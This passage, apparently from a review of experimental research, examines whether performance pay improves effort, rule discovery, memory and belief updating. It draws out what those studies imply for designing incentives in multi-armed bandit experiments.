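Brase also suggests, tentatively, that pay helps most when a problem is moderately difficult. Compared with course credit, performance pay raised success by 31 percentage points on the version with plain counts but by only 8 points on the easiest version. With 40 to 50 people in each group, this 23-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points. The pattern is also less clear when performance pay is compared with the flat fee, because the gain on the easiest version was then 19 points.

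The conditions favoured a large effect, because the extra $6 depended on a single answer that a student could work out with a few minutes of careful thought. In a bandit game, thinking carefully about any one choice adds little to a player's earnings.

### Finding a rule and following one

In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested whether money helps people discover a rule. Their task used eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour and were split into two groups of four. People guessed a card's group and then learned whether they were right. After 16 guesses in the first experiment, or 32 in the next four experiments, they took a test on all eight cards. The easiest rule depended on one feature, such as size. Others combined features or had exceptions, and the hardest grouping had no simple rule, so people had to memorise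 it.

Participants earned a bonus only for correct test answers beyond the four expected from guessing. The table shows the bonus for a perfect test.

| Experiment | People | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 418 | 6.25% chance of $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 97 | 6.25% chance of $10 | $10 |
| 3 | 93 | $0.64 | $10 |
| 4 | 31 | $0.08 per game | $4.92 per game |
| 5 | 318 | $0.08 per game | $4.92 per game |

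In the first three experiments, each person played at only one level of stakes. In the last two, everyone played two games at each level, so they could see how much more the higher-stakes games were worth.

None of the five experiments found a clear effect of stakes on test scores. The fifth, which was preregistered, was the largest of those that tested each person at both stake levels. People in it did slightly better on the two harder rules when the stakes were high. The data still favoured no effect, but only weakly (by factors of 1.6 and 3.0), so a small benefit remains possible.

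In the sixth experiment, people didn't have to discover the rule because it stayed on the screen. Each round showed 24 cards, always split 13 to 11 between two groups, and people had to say which group had more. Each of the 40 rounds was worth between 0 and 32 points, and points raised the chance of winning $10. The 200 participants spent much longer on valuable rounds and were slightly more accurate on them. The increase in time was greatest for complicated rules.

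Osborn Popp and colleagues conclude that money can encourage people to apply a known rule carefully but does little to help them find one. They suggest that discovery depends on insight and on working memory, which people can't expand at will. However, response times did not clearly rise with the stakes in the first five experiments, so people may not have tried harder. If they didn't, the experiments don't show what extra effort would have achieved. Even the low-stakes groups had some bonus, so the results also don't show what would happen with fixed pay.

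A bandit task partly resembles both of these tasks. A player first has to learn from feedback which arm is better, as in rule discovery, but there is no hidden rule to think of. When the screen shows each arm's record, comparing two averages is enough. The player then has to keep choosing the better arm, which is like following a rule, so a bonus might reduce lapses late in the game.

### Bonuses and visual memory

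If limited memory explains why money doesn't help discovery, a bonus should have little effect on a pure memory task. Van den Berg, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task*, showed people one to eight striped patches for a twentieth of a second. A second later, they had to turn a new patch to match the angle of one they had seen. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each person a maximum bonus of $0, $2, $6 or $10, on top of a $1 payment.

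The size of the bonus did not affect accuracy, and the data favoured no effect by a factor of 21. In a second experiment, people regularly received reminders about bonuses of between $0.50 and $4, and got no feedback that might have motivated them in other ways. The evidence against an effect was weaker here, with a factor of 2.9. The size of the bonus also did not affect people's ratings of how interesting the task was or how good they were at it. In a third experiment, the points for each round counted once, twice or four times towards the bonus. The data favoured no effect of this multiplier by a factor of 38.

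These results come from people who were making at least some effort. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone whose answers looked random. Going by the published group sizes, this removed 12 of 49 people (24%) in the group with no bonus and 23 of 140 (16%) in the groups with a bonus. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a bonus has the most room to increase effort among people who answer at random. In the third experiment, the researchers excluded about half of the participants for missing attention checks or answering at random. Bandit studies that exclude inattentive players before comparing payment groups may miss an effect of payment for the same reason.

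Van den Berg and colleagues added the third experiment partly because people may respond to a reward only when they can compare it with another. Schwab and Somerville (2022) did find this pattern in *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*. In their first experiment, 106 young adults watched four short educational videos and answered 32 questions. Those who earned 50 cents for each correct answer scored no better than those who earned nothing extra. In a second experiment, everyone watched two videos with paid questions and two with unpaid ones, and did better on the paid questions, both immediately and in a surprise quiz about a week later.

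But the bonus may not have raised people's total effort. They may have saved their attention for the paid videos and watched the unpaid ones less carefully than they would have without a bonus. A bandit experiment that alternated paid and unpaid blocks would have the same problem.

### When base pay is already high

Kaynar and Siddiq (2022), in *Estimating Effects of Incentive Contracts in Online Labor Platforms*, recruited 500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The workers looked for ten typing errors in a 500-word newspaper passage. They earned a base payment for finding at least a quarter of the errors and a bonus for finding at least three quarters. The amounts varied at random from worker to worker.

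UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* reports that raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who earned it from 21% to 36% when the base payment was low, but only from 34% to 37% when the base payment was $1. Many workers found no errors at all. Kaynar and Siddiq describe this as common on the site, where some people do little or nothing and hope to be paid anyway.

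When the bonus was small, raising the base payment had almost as much effect as raising the bonus did when the base was low. Workers had to find some errors to receive even the base payment, so raising it also gave them a reason to work. Kaynar and Siddiq's results therefore suggest that a bonus adds little when people already have a good reason to work. In most bandit experiments, participants receive the base fee however they play, and the results don't show that making such a fee generous would make a bonus less effective.

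### Differences between people

Average effects can hide people who respond strongly to money and others who don't respond at all. Bašić, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *One Size Fits All?*, studied this with 1,933 pupils at German secondary schools. The pupils spent 20 minutes marking and counting the 1s in tables of 0s and 1s, a task chosen because it is tedious and takes effort. Fixed pay was €6.50, and variable pay was 6 cents for each correct table. In a tournament, pupils earned 8 cents a table if they beat another pupil and 4 cents if they lost.

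The researchers assigned about half of the pupils to a payment scheme at random instead of letting them choose. These pupils' average output was between 120 and 125 tables under all three schemes. Output was significantly higher under variable pay than under the other two, but the difference was small compared with the standard deviation of 23 tables between pupils. Even pupils on fixed pay worked steadily at a boring task, perhaps partly because they were in school.

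The other pupils chose their own scheme, and their output differed much more between schemes. Those who chose the tournament completed almost 30% more tables than those who chose fixed pay. Most of this gap probably came from differences between the pupils who chose each scheme, since the schemes made little difference when the researchers assigned them.

Pupils' personality, willingness to take risks and family background hardly predicted their output under an assigned scheme. Their speed in an earlier session and their beliefs about how they ranked predicted it much better. But personality and willingness to take risks did help predict which scheme pupils chose.

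Selection can therefore look like an effect of pay. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered data-entry workers a choice between a piece rate and a fixed wage, and randomly varied the size of the fixed wage. He found evidence that a fixed wage reduces effort and attracts less productive workers. Online participants also usually know what a study pays before they sign up, so two bandit studies that advertise different payments may attract different people. Randomly assigning payments after people sign up avoids this problem.

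Some people don't seem to want to be paid. In *Leaving Money on the Table*, Shurchkov (2025) let people who completed a survey choose between a guaranteed gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of winning $100, and no payment, and almost 20% chose no payment. A bonus is unlikely to make such people try much harder, although they may already be trying.

### Tasks that come closer to a bandit

Counting tables, finding typing errors and remembering striped patches don't involve learning which option pays best. They show whether money makes people more diligent, which is relevant to careless choices in a bandit task, but they provide little evidence about exploration. Brase's problem involves probabilities, but people answered it once and received no feedback. In the card experiments, people learned from feedback, but they lost nothing by guessing during practice, whereas a bandit player may have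 to give up points to learn about an arm.

A belief-updating experiment from Zurich is closer to a bandit task, because participants learn from wins and losses. In *Part-Time Bayesians*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) studied the conflict between following the evidence and repeating a choice that won.

These can conflict, as in the following example, where the best strategy is the opposite of win-stay lose-shift. A hidden coin toss decides what is in two urns. After heads, four of the six balls in the left urn win, and so do all the balls in the right urn. After tails, two of the six balls in the left urn win, and none in the right urn do. If a player draws a winning ball from the left urn and puts it back, the chance that the coin landed heads is now 2/3, so the right urn wins with probability 2/3. The left urn wins with probability 2/3 × 4/6 + 1/3 × 2/6 = 5/9, so the player should switch.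 If the player instead draws a losing ball from the left urn and puts it back, the chances of winning are 4/9 for the left urn and 1/3 for the right, so the player should stay.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani fitted a mixture of four rules to people's choices: updating beliefs correctly, following wins and losses, repeating the last choice whatever happened, and ignoring the new evidence. Most people relied on the first two. Paradoxically, higher incentives made them follow wins and losses more. Larger stakes may make a win or a loss more noticeable, so that people react to it before they consider what they can infer from it about the urns. The same reaction would do much less harm in an ordinary bandit task, where a win is good evidence for the arm that produced it.

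Alós-Ferrer (2020) registered *Incentives and Bayesian Updating*, an online trial on the same question, with 600 people paid between 1 and 25 pence for each correct draw. The registry entry lists the trial as completed in 2021 but does not link to any results or paper, so it is unclear whether this is the experiment in the 2023 article.

In another closely related task, people repeatedly predict which of two events will happen next. If one event happens 70% of the time, someone who always predicts that event will be right 70% of the time. People often predict each event about as frequently as it happens, which makes them right only about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Siegel and Goldstein found in 1959 that incentives made people's predictions more accurate, and Camerer and Hogarth list this task among those where pay helps.

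The result may carry over to the later rounds of a bandit game, when a player knows which arm is better and gains little from trying the other. It is less informative about the early rounds, when a player has good reason to explore. In the prediction game, people see the outcome whatever they predict, so they learn nothing extra by predicting the rarer event.

### The dispute over compulsory incentives

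Gneezy thinks performance pay should remain standard in experimental economics, but he objects to journals rejecting every experiment without it. He points out that pay sometimes has no effect or does harm, and that its cost is hardest on young researchers with small budgets. Clearer instructions or more time might improve the data as much for less money, and a researcher who doesn't pay bonuses can afford a larger sample.

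Explaining the payment rule can also confuse people. Gneezy cites a study in which Danz and colleagues tested a widely used scheme that rewards people for reporting their beliefs truthfully. The participants knew the correct probability, so the researchers could tell when a report was wrong. When participants received detailed information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants reported truthfully every time.

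Economists argue for payment partly because it may reduce noise in people's choices. Cox and Sadiraj, whom Gneezy quotes, argue that larger payoffs may lead lazy or distracted people to make an effort to understand the task, and may also reduce random choices between actions that would otherwise have nearly the same consequences. Smith and Walker reviewed 31 experiments with monetary rewards and found that higher rewards tended to make behaviour less variable and closer to theoretical predictions.

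The other part of their case is Hertwig and Ortmann's argument that participants need something to maximise. Real money can also change behaviour in ways that imaginary money doesn't. In Holt and Laury's study of gambles, people became more cautious as the researchers multiplied real prizes by 20, 50 and 90. Multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect.

Some of Gneezy's objections are weaker for bandit tasks. A payment of 3 pence a point is easy to explain, so confusion should rarely be a problem. The economists' argument about goals is stronger here than in many experiments, because the standard models assume that people care about points. A bonus makes that assumption more plausible, but only slightly when most of the bonus doesn't depend on skill.

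Gneezy thinks that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. If he is right, researchers may be able to test without paying a bonus whether people explore more when more choices remain. They would have more reason to pay for performance when estimating how many points people will give up for information.
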